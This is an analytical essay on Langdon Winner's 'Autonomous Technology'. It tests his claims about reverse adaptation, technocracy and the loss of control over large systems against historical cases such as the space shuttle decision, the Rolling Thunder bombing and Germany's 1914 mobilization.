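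Winner's best example of the institutional kind is the measurement of performance. Once people have a technique for doing something, they want another to measure how well it is going, and the second can measure only some things. American colleges relied on computer-scored multiple-choice tests, which recorded only what a student could show by marking squares with a pencil during a four-hour examination. Students and teachers soon adapted to what the tests measured, so tests built to find out what students had learned at school were changing what schools taught. Winner reports that high-school seniors often spent most of their time practicing for the tests, and that people had begun to worry about their writing, which the tests did not measure. An official of the College Entrance Examination Board said teachers were warning the board that schools would not value writing unless the board tested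 it.

Ellul concluded from such developments that choice had become almost automatic. He argued that a person merely records the results of different techniques and picks the most efficient, and that a machine could do the same. Winner calls this one of the most unsettling arguments in Ellul's book, and in explaining it he writes that only "an extraordinary act of will" could reopen the question of ends.

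The school tests do not support this. Winner took the official's remark from a 1976 newspaper story headlined "Writing Test for College is Urged", so people inside the system had noticed the distortion and wanted to correct it. But their remedy was another test. They seem to have accepted that schools would teach writing seriously only if somebody measured it, which is the adaptation Winner was describing.

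### When a purpose gets in the way

Winner makes a stronger claim about what he calls megatechnical systems, which are very large, interconnected arrangements of people, devices and procedures, such as power grids and aerospace industries. Their parts depend on one another and on other systems, so the people in charge plan and seek control for the same reasons as Galbraith's firms.

Winner points out that a system's own purposes can upset these plans. An original goal may limit the system's growth. And if the public is truly free to set new goals, the managers face the same sort of uncertainty as with an unreliable supplier. They may find it easier to treat the goals as one more input and shape them to fit the system. Winner's basic hypothesis is that, beyond a certain level of technological development, freely chosen and strongly asserted purposes are "a luxury that can no longer be permitted".

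He adds that this is a flagrant failure if rationality is choosing means to suit one's ends, but a great success if it is arranging technical parts to work well together.

Winner describes five patterns, and the actor in his headings is always "the system." He explains that he means large aggregates in which people still think and act, and that the behavior belongs to the aggregate. This is defensible, but it can easily obscure who does what.

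Galbraith had described how large firms control markets so that they can plan. They can buy their suppliers and outlets, grow big enough to dictate prices to smaller companies, or agree on prices and quantities years ahead, ideally with the government as customer. His cases included General Motors, U.S. Steel and General Electric. Winner declines to go through them because he regards the whole matter as part of modern folklore.

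**Controlling regulators.** Winner thought railroads, oil companies, drug makers and public utilities had all come to dominate the agencies meant to regulate them. Nobody was surprised that Standard Oil spent millions to fight antipollution laws, or that the Food and Drug Administration let companies put untested additives into food. He thought the best examples were public bodies, such as the Army Corps of Engineers, that could more or less write their own orders.

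**Finding a new mission.** An organization that has achieved its goal may look for a new one to avoid closing. After putting people on the Moon, NASA proposed a space shuttle, aircraft that could take off from short runways, voyages to Mars, Venus and Jupiter, and colonies on asteroids. Winner thought the underlying argument for each was that nobody should break up the aerospace team. He saw the same reasoning in weapons contracts. The country may not need a particular bomber, but the manufacturer needs the contract and Los Angeles or Seattle needs the manufacturer, and "therefore the nation needs the aircraft". He hypothesized that if people consider a system important to society, and the system needs a new purpose to survive, they will support that purpose whatever its objective value.

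**Creating needs.** As in Galbraith's revised sequence, suppliers use advertising, product design and promotion to create the wants they can meet. Winner disagrees with the Marxist critics who called such wants "false". He thinks someone who says they absolutely must have an automatic garage door opener has that need, and that it is as real to them as any other. But the need is not autonomous, because it comes largely from a supplier's need to sell. Winner concedes that human needs have always depended on what was available, but he argues, without measuring it, that the planned stimulation of needs is now much greater than in any earlier period. He also admits that neither the critics nor the defenders of technological society have explained why people come to want almost any new thing.

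**Finding a crisis.** When support for growth fades, managers can announce a threat or a shortage. Winner accuses the Department of Defense of keeping several threats ready so that it can announce a "gap" in American weaponry whenever Congress loses interest in new hardware. This works best when the defense establishments of two continents can each cite the other as a threat. Shortages may be genuine, but the people who report one often control nearly all the information about it. Outsiders can then agree that the shortage exists without being able to ask what caused it or what else might be done.

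These patterns can combine. Winner noted that power companies were spending millions to advertise luxury appliances that use a lot of electricity while warning the public about the energy crisis. He called this "double reverse adaptation", because the companies promoted the need and then used the resulting shortage to argue for expansion.

Events in New York give this some support. According to Ecolex, a database of environmental law, the state's Public Service Commission found in 1973 that the utilities did not have enough fuel to supply all their customers through the coming winter, and ordered them to stop promoting electricity use in their advertising. But the companies had not arranged the shortage, which followed the Arab oil embargo. The commission also kept the ban after the shortage eased, over the utilities' objections, which a captured regulator would be unlikely to do. Central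 Hudson, one of the companies, challenged the ban in court, and in *Central Hudson Gas & Elec. v. Public Serv. Comm'n* (1980) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the state could not ban such advertising, because the Constitution protects it as speech. The company won, but through a constitutional right that businesses without large technical systems also have.

Winner does not claim that his patterns are universal. People sometimes decide what they want and then find the means, and sometimes this process mixes with reverse adaptation. He also does not claim that reverse adaptation is inherently wrong. He complains that people who expect tools to behave like tools will keep misunderstanding what happens. He expects reverse adaptation to become more important as large systems take over more of social life.

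### No single center

At this point Winner breaks with Ellul, on whom he has relied throughout. Ellul thought that technical progress eventually leads to one dominant state. Separate electricity networks, for example, are costly and awkward to run, so engineers connect them. The same pressure operates across the whole economy, and only the state can coordinate the result. Power then passes to an elite of planners and administrators, whatever the constitution says.

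Winner complains that writers use the word "centralization" loosely. They may mean that a few large producers replace many small ones, that a head office directs everything within an organization, or that the state ends up controlling all the organizations. Social scientists had gathered much evidence against the claims about head offices and the state, such as findings that departments use the information they hold to frustrate control from above. Some of these researchers cheerfully concluded that democracy was inevitable. Winner remarks that if this organization theory had existed during the French Revolution, it would probably have given the world "the self-storming Bastille". He notes that most large organizations were still hierarchies and were trying to remain so.

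Winner bases his own objection to Ellul on reverse adaptation. Just before the final merger that Ellul predicts, there would be several huge systems, each run by people practiced at securing their own money, laws and customers. These people would have the motive and the power to resist a central planner. Winner therefore expects power to be dispersed among specialized systems, each making demands on the state. The nineteenth-century railroads influenced even the institution of property, and the petroleum industry of his own day had comparable privileges.

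This leads Winner to redefine technocracy, which usually means rule by technical experts. Researchers who looked for such rulers had found mixed evidence. Winner proposes that technocracy exists wherever the condition of existing technical systems largely determines public decisions, whoever makes them. A senator without an engineering degree can see that jobs and the electricity supply are at stake, and will reach much the same conclusion as an expert. *Reframing Technocracy* highlights a passage in which Winner describes an order where "no persons or groups rule at all".

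Winner's version is more plausible than Ellul's because it does not require rival organizations to give up their independence. But it creates a problem for his theory. If oil companies, railroads and armed forces all press the government for what they want, that looks very much like ordinary politics.

### Is this just interest-group politics?

Winner offers his theory as a supplement to the usual American account of politics as bargaining between interests and to the Marxist account of class rule. He thinks people's motives change when they turn to technologies to solve their problems, and that neither account captures this. He goes further against the Marxists and asserts that people of any class who took control would have to maintain and extend the technology in much the same way, which his question "What governs?" had only suggested.

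Winner's main evidence is the Soviet Union. In *State and Revolution*, written on the eve of the 1917 revolution, Lenin looked forward to workers running the economy and eventually to the end of the division of labor. He also insisted on the strict discipline of modern industry, and soon afterwards he called for Russia to adopt the Taylor system, an American method of raising productivity by analyzing workers' movements. He assumed these aims were compatible. Winner judges that the Soviet state did remarkably well at growth, productivity and military strength but "failed miserably" at abolishing classes and giving workers control. The pattern of work inside the factories changed very little under their new owners.

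This case is useful because the rulers changed while much of the technology stayed the same. But Winner acknowledges that war, economic crisis, factional conflict and the leaders' personalities also mattered, and says it would be absurd to attribute everything to technology. A simpler explanation is that real worker control of the factories would have threatened the party's hold on power, so its leaders had reason to prevent it whatever the machines required. Winner also considers whether China was managing things differently, but finds the evidence inconclusive.

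Winner also suggests that one could work out how much of the federal budget, or of what consumers spend in a year, reflects purposes that people chose freely and how much reflects reverse adaptation, but he says that this is not his present purpose. The test would be difficult because knowing that money was spent on a bomber does not tell researchers why it was spent. They would have to agree in advance on what marks a purpose as reverse-adapted, or they would simply count the projects they disliked.

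NASA offers a smaller test, since historians know a lot about how the shuttle won approval. Some of the record fits Winner closely. In August 1971, Caspar Weinberger, then deputy head of the White House budget office, urged President Nixon to protect the agency from deep cuts. He argued in his memorandum, *Future of NASA* (Weinberger, 1971), that the shuttle would keep valuable scientists and technicians at work who would be hard to employ elsewhere, and that NASA's teams would be very difficult to reassemble once they had broken up. This is almost exactly the argument Winner attributed to the agency, except that it came from a budget official.

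NASA's staff also managed information as Winner describes. Heppenheimer (1999), in *The Space Shuttle Decision*, reports that in May 1971 the budget office proposed a limit on NASA's spending, which forced the agency to look for a cheaper design. The two sides then fought over how big the shuttle should be. William Lilly, NASA's chief budget officer, made sure that every answer to the budget office went through him. He recalled that NASA produced studies partly to discredit the budget staff, and that "any way we could embarrass them, we did it". In the last week of 1971, an economist on that staff was still arguing that an existing rocket, the Titan III, was the most cost-effective choice. A few days later the head of the budget office, George Shultz, approved the full-sized shuttle, at an estimated development cost of $5.5 billion.

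Other parts of the record count against Winner. NASA had wanted much more than a shuttle. In 1969 a government task group recommended a program leading to a crewed mission to Mars, but Nixon declined to support it. The agency's funding had been falling since 1966. Weinberger told Nixon that the real reason for the planned cuts was that NASA lay entirely within the 28 percent of the federal budget that the government could control. "We cut it because it is cuttable," he wrote. His examples of spending that officials could not control were welfare and interest on the national debt, neither of which is a megatechnical system. In this budget, at least, the rigid commitments were legal and political, and a very large technical system was among the easier things to cut.

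The White House also tried to find the aerospace industry different work. In the second half of 1971, Nixon's advisers collected proposals for using its skills at home, including high-speed trains and two-way television. By Christmas they had rejected them all. The railway plan would have involved several thousand government jurisdictions and might have upset union work rules. Heppenheimer writes that Nixon instead gave the industry "an election-year gift" by keeping its resources in aerospace. However, an official who attended the meetings said that nobody had treated the shuttle as an alternative to these proposals. Winner could fairly point out that an industry built for one purpose had proved hard to turn to another, but by Heppenheimer's account the obstacles came largely from politics outside aerospace.

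Electoral politics explains the shuttle more directly. In *President Nixon's 1972 Announcement on the Space Shuttle*, Nixon (1972) publicly justified it as a way to turn space into "familiar territory". Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare attribute the decision to the coming election and to falling aerospace employment in California, Texas and Florida. A president who wanted votes in those states had reason to approve a project even if it was not essential to anyone's way of life.

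The weapons cases look similar. Reilly explains the rising cost of American defense by public choice theory, which treats officials and contractors as people responding to their own incentives. That explanation needs no assumption about what the technology requires. Some of Winner's evidence is even easier to explain. As he was writing, Japan and the Netherlands were in uproar because Lockheed had paid bribes to sell its aircraft there. But the industry history *The Jetmakers* gives two reasons why the American government kept such firms in business. The government feared the economic damage from a large bankruptcy, as it would with any big employer. It also doubted that anyone else could supply equipment of the same quality as quickly, and this second reason supports Winner's view because it shows dependence on a particular technical capacity.

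Organizations that own no large technical system also commonly look for new missions. The March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio, turned to birth defects once vaccines had brought the disease under control. Engineers are also not the only people who lobby regulators and exaggerate threats. To show that technology adds something to the explanation, Winner would need cases where his account and the interest-group account lead to different expectations. A good case would be a system with little political support that hostile leaders still keep and extend because too much else would stop working without it. Power grids and water supplies are better candidates than NASA, since hardly anything in daily life depended on flights to the Moon.

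His hypothesis about new missions has a further weakness. One of his examples is the supersonic airliner that Boeing was developing with public money. Congress stopped paying for it in 1971, although Nixon was strongly committed to it. Winner could answer that the hypothesis applies only to systems people consider important enough to society, and that they did not consider the airliner important enough. But if the only way to tell how important people consider a system is whether they keep paying for it, no outcome could count against the hypothesis.

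## Why people who depend on a system cannot direct it (1977)

In the seventh chapter of the book, Winner argues that people who know exactly what they want from a technical system usually still can't get it, because hardly anyone understands the systems they depend on well enough to direct them. He returns to the belief that people know best what they themselves have made. Earlier he had shown only that this knowledge is divided into small pieces among specialists, and now he tries to show that everyone loses control as a result.

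Winner considers the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes the most eloquent modern defender of this belief. Hobbes thought geometry was certain because people draw its lines themselves, and that political philosophy could be just as certain because people make the state themselves. He described the state as an artificial man whose artificial soul was the sovereign's power, and thought its maker could know all of it in advance. Ellul's writings on technique also describe a vast artificial creature with a will of its own, but nobody designed that will. It emerged after millions of people joined parts they had built separately.

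Winner suggests that people call technology autonomous when they can't make sense of complicated things they meet every day, much as a skeptic may explain the word "soul" as a name for whatever science doesn't yet understand about people. He doesn't ask readers to take the idea of autonomous technology literally, which is a large retreat from Ellul, since it turns a claim about technology into a claim about what people fail to understand.

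### Knowing more and understanding less

Winner accepts that mankind knows more than ever, and mentions an estimate that scientific knowledge was doubling every decade. But he measures ignorance by how much of the available knowledge a person or group does not understand. If a doctor reads a tenth of the medical literature, and keeps reading at the same pace while the literature doubles, she ends up reading a twentieth of it without having forgotten anything. Winner calls this relative ignorance, and thinks it is growing fast.

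The measure is a little unfair, because by this standard a discovery about the moons of Jupiter makes almost everyone more ignorant. Ignorance matters for control when people depend on the things they don't understand. The writer Arthur Koestler had complained that modern people use taps, heating pipes and light switches without any idea of the principles behind them, and he called such a person an "urban barbarian". He blamed a refusal to take an interest. Winner accepts the description but not the explanation, because even someone who was interested could learn only a tiny part of what they would need to know to understand their surroundings.

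People cannot direct the systems they depend on partly because of how technical work advances. Specialists divide a problem into pieces, solve them and put the results together. The public receives the finished product, while the knowledge behind it stays with the specialists. Winner calls it *manifest social complexity* when a society has so many specialized parts, and so many links between them, that nobody can comprehend the whole. Its members have to trust that specialists in other fields know their jobs and that everything somehow fits together. Winner calls this way of understanding the world "basically religious rather than scientific".

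People can reasonably rely on a system they do not understand. An airline passenger who knows nothing about jet engines can still find out how often the airline's planes crash, and licenses, inspections and lawsuits help keep specialists honest. But a good safety record shows only that the planes usually arrive. It would not help a passenger judge whether a country should build more airports, or what else it could do with the money.

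### When the work moves inside a machine

Winner thinks electronics made the problem worse by hiding much of the complexity. Banks, travel agents, factories and distributors were starting to use computers for business that people had done face to face or on paper. He thought money might disappear within another decade or so, leaving only instant computerized accounting. He calls the result *concealed electronic complexity*. The connections are as intricate as before, but they are now inside a device, where the public can't see them.

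The important change is that a person no longer has to attend to each step. Suppose a bank clerk turns down a loan. The clerk has read the application and can explain the refusal, and after a few such cases may notice that the bank's rule produces absurd results in one part of town. A computer may apply the same rule faster and with fewer mistakes, but nobody has looked at the application, so no employee can explain the case from memory or might have objected to it.

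On the other hand, engineers can run a program on thousands of invented applications and study its instructions line by line, which they can't do with a clerk. So hidden complexity is not always harder to examine, but someone has to be assigned to examine it, whereas the clerk noticed things in the course of ordinary work.

Winner compares people in this position to newborns, for whom the world is a buzzing chaos. Children gradually make sense of it, but he thinks adults in a technological society never do. They understand enough for a job, a family and a home, and learn not to look much further.

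### Is it enough to know where to plug in?

One might object that none of this is a problem, because people only need access to a system, not an understanding of it. They can run a garbage disposal without understanding plumbing, or take a flight without knowing how the airline is organized. On this view, ignorance is liberating because it leaves people time to travel, talk to their friends and do many other things their ancestors could not.

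Winner replies that these busy people are remarkably passive. They do a great deal with their gadgets but have almost no influence over the design or operation of the systems behind them. He calls this utilization. He finds the same attitude in the consumer movement of his day. Its members demanded safe and healthy products but assumed that nobody would need to watch producers who behaved responsibly. Winner thinks they hoped to go back to not caring how things were made.

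This somewhat underestimates consumers. The American campaign for safer cars in the 1960s led to federal standards that changed how manufacturers designed cars, though few of the campaign's supporters could have designed one. People often direct work they don't understand. Patients decide whether to have an operation they couldn't perform, and a town council can choose where to put a bridge without knowing how to calculate the load.

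To direct a system, people need to know what their options are and what resulted from earlier choices, and they need someone to carry out their decision. Koestler's urban barbarian, who doesn't understand how the things he uses work, may have all of this. So Winner's conclusion requires him to show that people also don't know what their systems do or what the alternatives are. His wartime cases are about this kind of ignorance.

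### Tools for seeing the whole

Others hoped that better intellectual tools would restore an overview. In an earlier essay, Winner had examined such tools, including systems theory, artificial intelligence and new ways of coding large amounts of information. He found them effective for certain tasks, but none gave people a more intelligible picture of the whole.

Winner's example is the general systems theory of the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, who thought that specialization had confined scientists to "private universes". Bertalanffy wanted researchers in each field to build mathematical models of the systems they studied and then compare the models. Where two models had the same structure, the researchers would have found a principle that applied to systems in general. For instance, the same equation can describe the growth of bacteria and of savings at compound interest. Enough of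 these principles might have reunited the sciences. But Bertalanffy later complained that universities were teaching systems theory as one more technical specialty among hundreds, and Winner concludes that the intended remedy for specialization had become another example of it.

Winner could survey only the tools of the 1970s, and the failure of one program doesn't show that every other will fail. But his example suggests a difficulty that better tools would not automatically remove. If a tool is too complicated for most people to understand, they have to take its overview on faith, as they previously took the specialists' word. It would help them only if they could check its conclusions more easily than they could have reached them. Anyone can check a weather forecast by seeing whether it rained, but there is no such easy check on a forecast of what a new industry will do to a society over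 thirty years.

### Lindblom's case for small steps

The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that nobody needed an overview. Herbert Simon and others had described rational decision-making as a comprehensive survey of the options and their consequences. Lindblom objected that this requires mental capacities and information that people don't have. He recommended "disjointed incrementalism", in which officials consider only policies that differ slightly from the existing one, and need to understand only the choice in front of them. He believed that most organizations already worked this way.

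Lindblom argued in "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959) that other people would attend to the many things this seems to leave out. If one agency neglects a value, another will probably have that value as its main concern and will object. A highway department that ignores wildlife, for example, will hear from the people responsible for wildlife. Lindblom claimed that mutual adjustment often serves the values of the whole society better than any attempt to comprehend them all at once, though he didn't claim that every interest has a watchdog powerful enough to protect it.

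Winner sees here a modern version of Adam Smith's invisible hand, by which people who pursue their own gain unintentionally promote the good of society. He asks why groups that know and care little about each other's welfare should produce harmony. Lindblom answered that they bargain and make changes in moderate steps. He wrote that societies can absorb certain kinds of change only "if they occur slowly". Winner suggests that beyond some level of complexity or speed, the invisible hand may fail, or a second, malevolent hand may prove stronger. He points to the modern city, where people installed one technical system after another to improve things and ended up with as many new problems as benefits.

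Winner and Lindblom both think that nobody sees the whole, but they disagree about how much that matters. Winner's remarks on cities are too general to settle the question. The withdrawal of leaded petrol and CFCs is better evidence. American regulators reduced lead in several steps, and governments kept revising the Montreal Protocol as they learned more, much as Lindblom would have advised, and neither effort needed a comprehensive view of society.

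But adjustment began only after someone had noticed the harm and someone had the authority to act on it. For lead, this took half a century. With CFCs, a refrigerator maker attending carefully to its own business had no reason to think about the stratosphere, so scientists had to look well beyond any one firm's concerns to find the danger. Lindblom's method is good at correcting problems once they have a watchdog, but much worse at finding them before then.

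### Counting bridges in North Vietnam

Winner uses war to show what happens when the people in charge of a large system lose track of what it is doing. He admits that such cases are exceptions, but thinks there had been enough of them in the twentieth century to cause concern.

In the summer of 1966, American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam intensively in a campaign called Rolling Thunder, meant to disrupt the North's supplies and break its will to support the war in South Vietnam. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that advised the Pentagon, spent months evaluating the campaign. Its study later became public as part of the Pentagon Papers, the leaked official history of the war. The analysts found that the bombing had "no measurable direct effect" on the North's ability to keep fighting in the South at the current level. They also found that it had strengthened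 popular support for the government in Hanoi, because people rallied to resist the attacks.

Winner is more interested in why the Pentagon had not already known this. Its intelligence staff were good at counting the bridges, roads and railroad tracks that the bombs destroyed, but they evaluated the bombing of the North separately from the war in the South. Nobody systematically studied whether the damage in the North was affecting the enemy's ability or will to fight in the South, although the whole policy depended on that effect. The analysts concluded that they had no firm basis for saying whether any feasible level of effort would achieve the stated aims.

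The Pentagon's advisers nevertheless recommended a new technical system, a barrier of sensors and weapons across the zone between North and South Vietnam. They warned that the equipment for a much more effective barrier would probably not be available for at least 18 months to two years. They expected the North Vietnamese to eventually overcome even that equipment, so the Americans would have to keep improving the barrier. Winner finds it almost comic that the advisers proposed to start again with another technology after showing that the Pentagon could not tell whether the first was working.

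President Johnson had the authority to end the bombing campaign, and did so in the fall of 1968, more than two years after the period the analysts had studied. The analysts had worked out what was wrong from information the government could obtain, so the bombing was not too complex to understand. It is a very good example of people lacking the knowledge they needed to direct something, because they had excellent figures on the means and almost none on the end. That lack of knowledge does less to explain why the bombing continued after the analysts had supplied what was missing. Johnson's reasons may have had more to do with politics and the fear of appearing to lose than with anything he failed to understand.

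Winner mentions another incident from the same war that fits his theory better. An air strike, scheduled weeks in advance, wrecked a diplomatic approach that might have led to peace talks. A telephone call could have stopped the strike, but nobody remembered to cancel it. The people who knew about the diplomacy were not thinking about the bombing schedule, and the people who ran the schedule did not know that the strike mattered. This kind of failure can happen without bad motives or a lack of authority when knowledge is spread across too many places.

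### The Kaiser's countermand

Winner's best-known case concerns the afternoon of August 1, 1914, when Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered his army to mobilize after Russia had not answered a German ultimatum. The order set in motion the Schlieffen plan, which Germany's General Staff had been developing in various forms since 1892. The plan was for a two-front war in which most of the army would strike quickly at France before turning against Russia.

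The plan depended on the railways. Winner takes his figures from Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*. One army corps needed 6,010 railway cars: 170 for officers, 965 for infantry, 2,960 for cavalry and 1,915 for artillery and supply wagons. These cars made up 140 trains, and supplies needed another 140. Deploying all forty corps would have taken about 11,000 trains. The timetable even specified how many axles would cross a given bridge within a given time.

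Later that day a telegram arrived from the German ambassador in London, who believed that Britain might keep France out of the war. The Kaiser was delighted and told the chief of the General Staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to march the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that "it cannot be done". He said that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men, and that if the Kaiser tried, he would have a disorganized mob without supplies. The arrangements had taken a year of work, Moltke said, and could not be altered.

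Winner concludes that the Kaiser knew only how to start the mechanism. Once he had given the order, it was "for all intents and purposes irreversible". Winner acknowledges Tuchman's view that the Germans could have halted the plan, but says this was no comfort to the Kaiser at the time.

The evidence that they could have changed it comes from Hermann von Staab, who ran the General Staff's railway department. In a 2013 HistoryNet article, the military writer Peter Tsouras explains that Moltke never asked Staab whether the trains could go east instead. Staab learned of the conversation only after the war and took it as an insult to his department. In 1925 he published a book to show that he could have moved four armies, about a million men, to the east in ten days. His staff had practiced rerouting trains every year in case the situation changed.

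Staab had his department's reputation to defend, and by then nobody could test his claim. The historian Annika Mombauer found that Moltke's staff had scrapped the eastern deployment plan in 1913, a finding Seligmann (2001) discusses in a review of her study of Moltke. Tsouras's claim that the General Staff had a carefully prepared plan for an attack in the east therefore seems to be wrong. The trains might have carried the men east, but the armies would have arrived without an up-to-date plan for what to do there. Moltke was probably right that he could not simply turn the army around that evening.

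Winner's version leaves out what happened next. According to DW's *Helmuth von Moltke*, Wilhelm did order a halt to the mobilization against France, though Moltke soon reversed the order. The Kaiser also refused to let troops march into Luxembourg until he had heard from his cousin, King George V of Britain. The king's telegram made clear that the ambassador had misunderstood the British position. Historydraft's *Wrong Information* recounts that the Kaiser then told Moltke, "Now you can do what you want". So the Kaiser's command had some effect for several hours. The invasion went ahead after the political reason for delaying it had disappeared, not because the railways had made it impossible to stop.

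Moltke, the only expert in the room when the Kaiser asked whether the army could turn east, also badly wanted the answer to be no. Seligmann, following Mombauer, describes him as an ardent advocate of war who had told Germany's leaders for years that they should fight soon, while they could still win. He privately expected a long and exhausting war but kept this from them because he knew it might change their minds.

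Moltke had also helped to make the plan rigid by adding a surprise attack on the Belgian fortress of Liège, which had to happen very quickly. As 1914-1918-online's *Moltke, Helmuth Johannes Ludwig von* (2016) explains, this put the army under great time pressure and "left no room for political solutions". Because of this change and the loss of the eastern plan, the Kaiser had fewer choices than he thought. But identifiable officers had made these decisions within the previous few years, and they could have made them differently.

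Melman's remark about captives of other men fits this episode at least as well as Winner's theory does. The Kaiser did lose control through ignorance, as Winner says, but much of that control passed to Moltke. A ruler who knew a little more could have asked Staab for a second opinion without having to understand the timetables himself.

Historians have long argued over whether military schedules dragged Europe's leaders into the First World War, as Tuchman believed. Marc Trachtenberg observes in *New Light on 1914?*, a debate published by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), that the idea has always appealed to people because it absolves the politicians. He still considers a version of it "largely correct" for Russia, whose general mobilization cut short negotiations that might have succeeded. But he adds that leaders had become serious about negotiating only because military preparations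 had made war look likely. Dale Copeland, another contributor, thinks the order of the mobilizations is a distraction, since Germany preferred a continental war to any settlement. Holger Herwig gives Tuchman's idea less credit in *The Marne, 1914* (2009), and notes that no government cited an unstoppable military timetable when it decided for war.

Tsar Nicholas II of Russia gave an answer much like Moltke's. In the last days of July, he ordered his troops to mobilize, withdrew the order and then issued it again, according to the notes to *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams*. Shortly afterwards he told the German ambassador that recalling the mobilization was technically impossible, as Mental Floss' *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia* recounts. Recalling it may have become harder as more men reported for duty. But the Tsar had already withdrawn the order once, and "technically impossible"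 was also a convenient thing to tell the ambassador of a hostile power.

### Nobody did it

If nobody understands what a large system is doing, it can also be hard to say who is responsible when it does something terrible. Most people have met a harmless form of this when a bank makes an error in their statement and finding out who was at fault isn't worth the trouble. Winner reports that in the late 1960s a presidential panel often could not discover where in the Pentagon officials had made important decisions or who deserved the credit or blame.

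He then discusses two trials for mass murder. Adolf Eichmann, who organized the trains that took Jews to the Nazi death camps, went on trial in Jerusalem in 1961. His lawyers argued that he had been only a "small cog" in a vast system and that his job was to make the trains run efficiently. Ten years later, an American court-martial tried Lieutenant William Calley for the massacre of civilians at My Lai in Vietnam. Calley's defense presented him as a cipher in the army's machinery and a scapegoat for his superiors. His superiors said that they had not known what was happening and could not control everything in the field. Winner notes that "everyone is safe except the victims" when people can claim innocence either because they were too close to the killing or because they were too far away.

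In ordinary ethics, some excuses are valid, such as that of a driver who hits a pedestrian while swerving to avoid another car. Winner argues that a complex organization constantly provides such excuses to everyone in it. Each person can truthfully say that they followed a procedure, lacked information or had no authority over the rest of the organization. He writes that "the very notion of moral agency begins to dissolve".

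The judges in Jerusalem convicted Eichmann and the court-martial convicted Calley, which shows that people can refuse the excuse and hold individuals responsible when they want to. But the aftermath of My Lai partly supports Winner, because Calley was the only soldier the army convicted for the massacre. It was much easier to prove the guilt of a man who had fired a rifle than that of officers who had created the conditions for the massacre or failed to investigate it.

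Winner expected automated weapons to make this worse. The United States was developing an "electronic battlefield" in Southeast Asia, in which remote sensors detected movement and human operators decided where to attack. Raphael Littauer and Norman Uphoff, who edited a study of the air war, pointed out that a seismic sensor can't distinguish a truck full of arms from a school bus. The operator might be in an air-conditioned trailer hundreds of miles away, looking at lights on a panel. They also quoted a retired general who had noticed during war games that officers with remote weapons were much more willing to use enormous firepower. Winner admits he knew of no rigorous research on the question, and one general's memory of war games is weak evidence.

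Computers also raised the possibility of a machine that its makers could not predict. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote that someone who sets up an evolving program may not understand its limits, and therefore does not deserve full responsibility or full credit for what it does. Minsky was thinking of programs that play checkers better than the people who wrote them. Winner asks what would prevent such a program from "developing a lethal edge", and who would be responsible if it did.

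But Minsky's conclusion doesn't follow. A programmer who releases a program they know they can't predict has chosen to take that risk and can be blamed for the choice. The law already treats some activities this way. A person who keeps a tiger is liable if it mauls a neighbor, even if they couldn't have foreseen the attack. Legislators can likewise decide in advance which person or company will be liable for a system, even if nobody fully understands it. That wouldn't give anyone control over the system, but it would give the liable person or company a strong reason to seek control or to leave the system switched off.

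Winner would probably have replied that powerful people can evade such rules. He describes the practice of "plausible deniability", which Watergate and revelations about American intelligence agencies had recently made notorious. Officials arranged for damaging information not to reach them, so that they could later say truthfully that they had not known. For the same reason, he doubted that it would do much good to teach ethics to engineers and then employ them in organizations that make responsible conduct impossible. But officials who practiced deniability were exploiting complexity deliberately, and they understood their organizations well enough to know which reports to avoid.

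## Winner's remedies (1977 to 1986)

Winner did not think people had to accept all this, and the last chapter of *Autonomous Technology* discusses what they might do. He offers his suggestions with some embarrassment. He complains that readers expect a book like his to end with a program, and says that broad, easy solutions soon become "cheap merchandise". His suggestions start from an unusual reading of Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), from which he takes the idea that people have duties towards what they make.

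### What Victor Frankenstein did wrong

Most people know the Frankenstein story from films. In Winner's summary of the Hollywood version, a deranged doctor mistakenly gives an artificial man a criminal's brain, the creature runs wild, and the townspeople kill him. Someone who knows only this version might conclude that the doctor should never have tried to create a man, or should have made sure he used the right brain.

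In the novel, Victor Frankenstein, a young man from Geneva, brings to life a creature without a criminal brain, then panics and runs out of the room. The creature finds him in his bedroom, smiles and tries to speak. Victor runs away again, and the next morning he leaves the house without making any arrangements for the creature. They do not meet again for more than two years. In that time the creature learns to talk by listening to a family in a cottage, teaches himself to read and finishes *Paradise Lost*. When he introduces himself to the family, they are terrified.

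When Victor and the creature finally meet in the Alps, the creature argues his case rather well. He says he will be docile if Victor does his duty as a maker, and murderous if he does not. He would have liked to join human society, but they agree that it is probably too late, and Victor promises to make him a female companion. Winner remarks that Victor plans to solve a problem caused by technology with more technology. Halfway through making her, Victor realizes that she might reject an agreement made before she existed, and that the pair might have children. He tears her to pieces while the creature watches. The creature later kills Victor's bride, and Victor dies while hunting him.

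Winner thinks *Frankenstein* is about "things that have been created but not in a context of sufficient care". On this reading, Victor's great fault was trying to forget the creature once he had made it. He had brought something powerful into the world, so he had a continuing duty to find a place for it among people and to deal with what followed. Winner adds that Victor first believed his invention would be perfect and later believed it was a disaster he could do nothing about, and either belief excused him from looking after it.

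Winner finds the same forgetfulness in all technical activity. He calls technology a "license to forget", because people invent a thing so that they can have it and stop thinking about it. He grants that this has served mankind well on the whole, and says he has not forgotten the benefits, since "I live here too".

The parallel with Victor is loose, because Victor worked alone and knew what he had abandoned, whereas many people built the electricity grid. Winner gives the duty to "those who build and maintain the technological order", but he had just spent a chapter explaining how easily responsibility disappears among such people. He is also lenient toward the creature, reporting that it killed a young boy unintentionally. In the novel, the creature strangles the child after learning that he is a Frankenstein, then plants evidence that sends an innocent servant to the gallows. Better care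 might have prevented this, but some inventions may be dangerous however well people look after them. In those cases, Victor's refusal to finish the second creature looks more sensible than Winner suggests.

### Technology as legislation

In Winner's view, most people who worked on technology policy in the 1970s thought that technology *requires* legislation. They tried to predict technology's harmful effects, put a price on them and share the costs fairly. They might ask whether the noise of a jet airport outweighed the convenience of having it in the middle of town. Winner expected this approach to do well in universities and government, and considered it "entirely safe". He objected that the decision to use a technology at all usually matters far more than the rules for using it.

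Winner wanted people to recognize that technology *is* legislation. Laws set what people may do and who has authority over whom, and technical designs can do the same. A small example is the special fuel inlet on American cars built for unleaded petrol. A driver could ignore a sign at the filling station but had to tamper with the car to get around the inlet. Larger systems settle matters such as whether people can get to work without a car. He thinks that new technologies together make up an evolving constitution that nobody has debated, and he compares the public to the American founders if they had slept through the Philadelphia convention of 1787.

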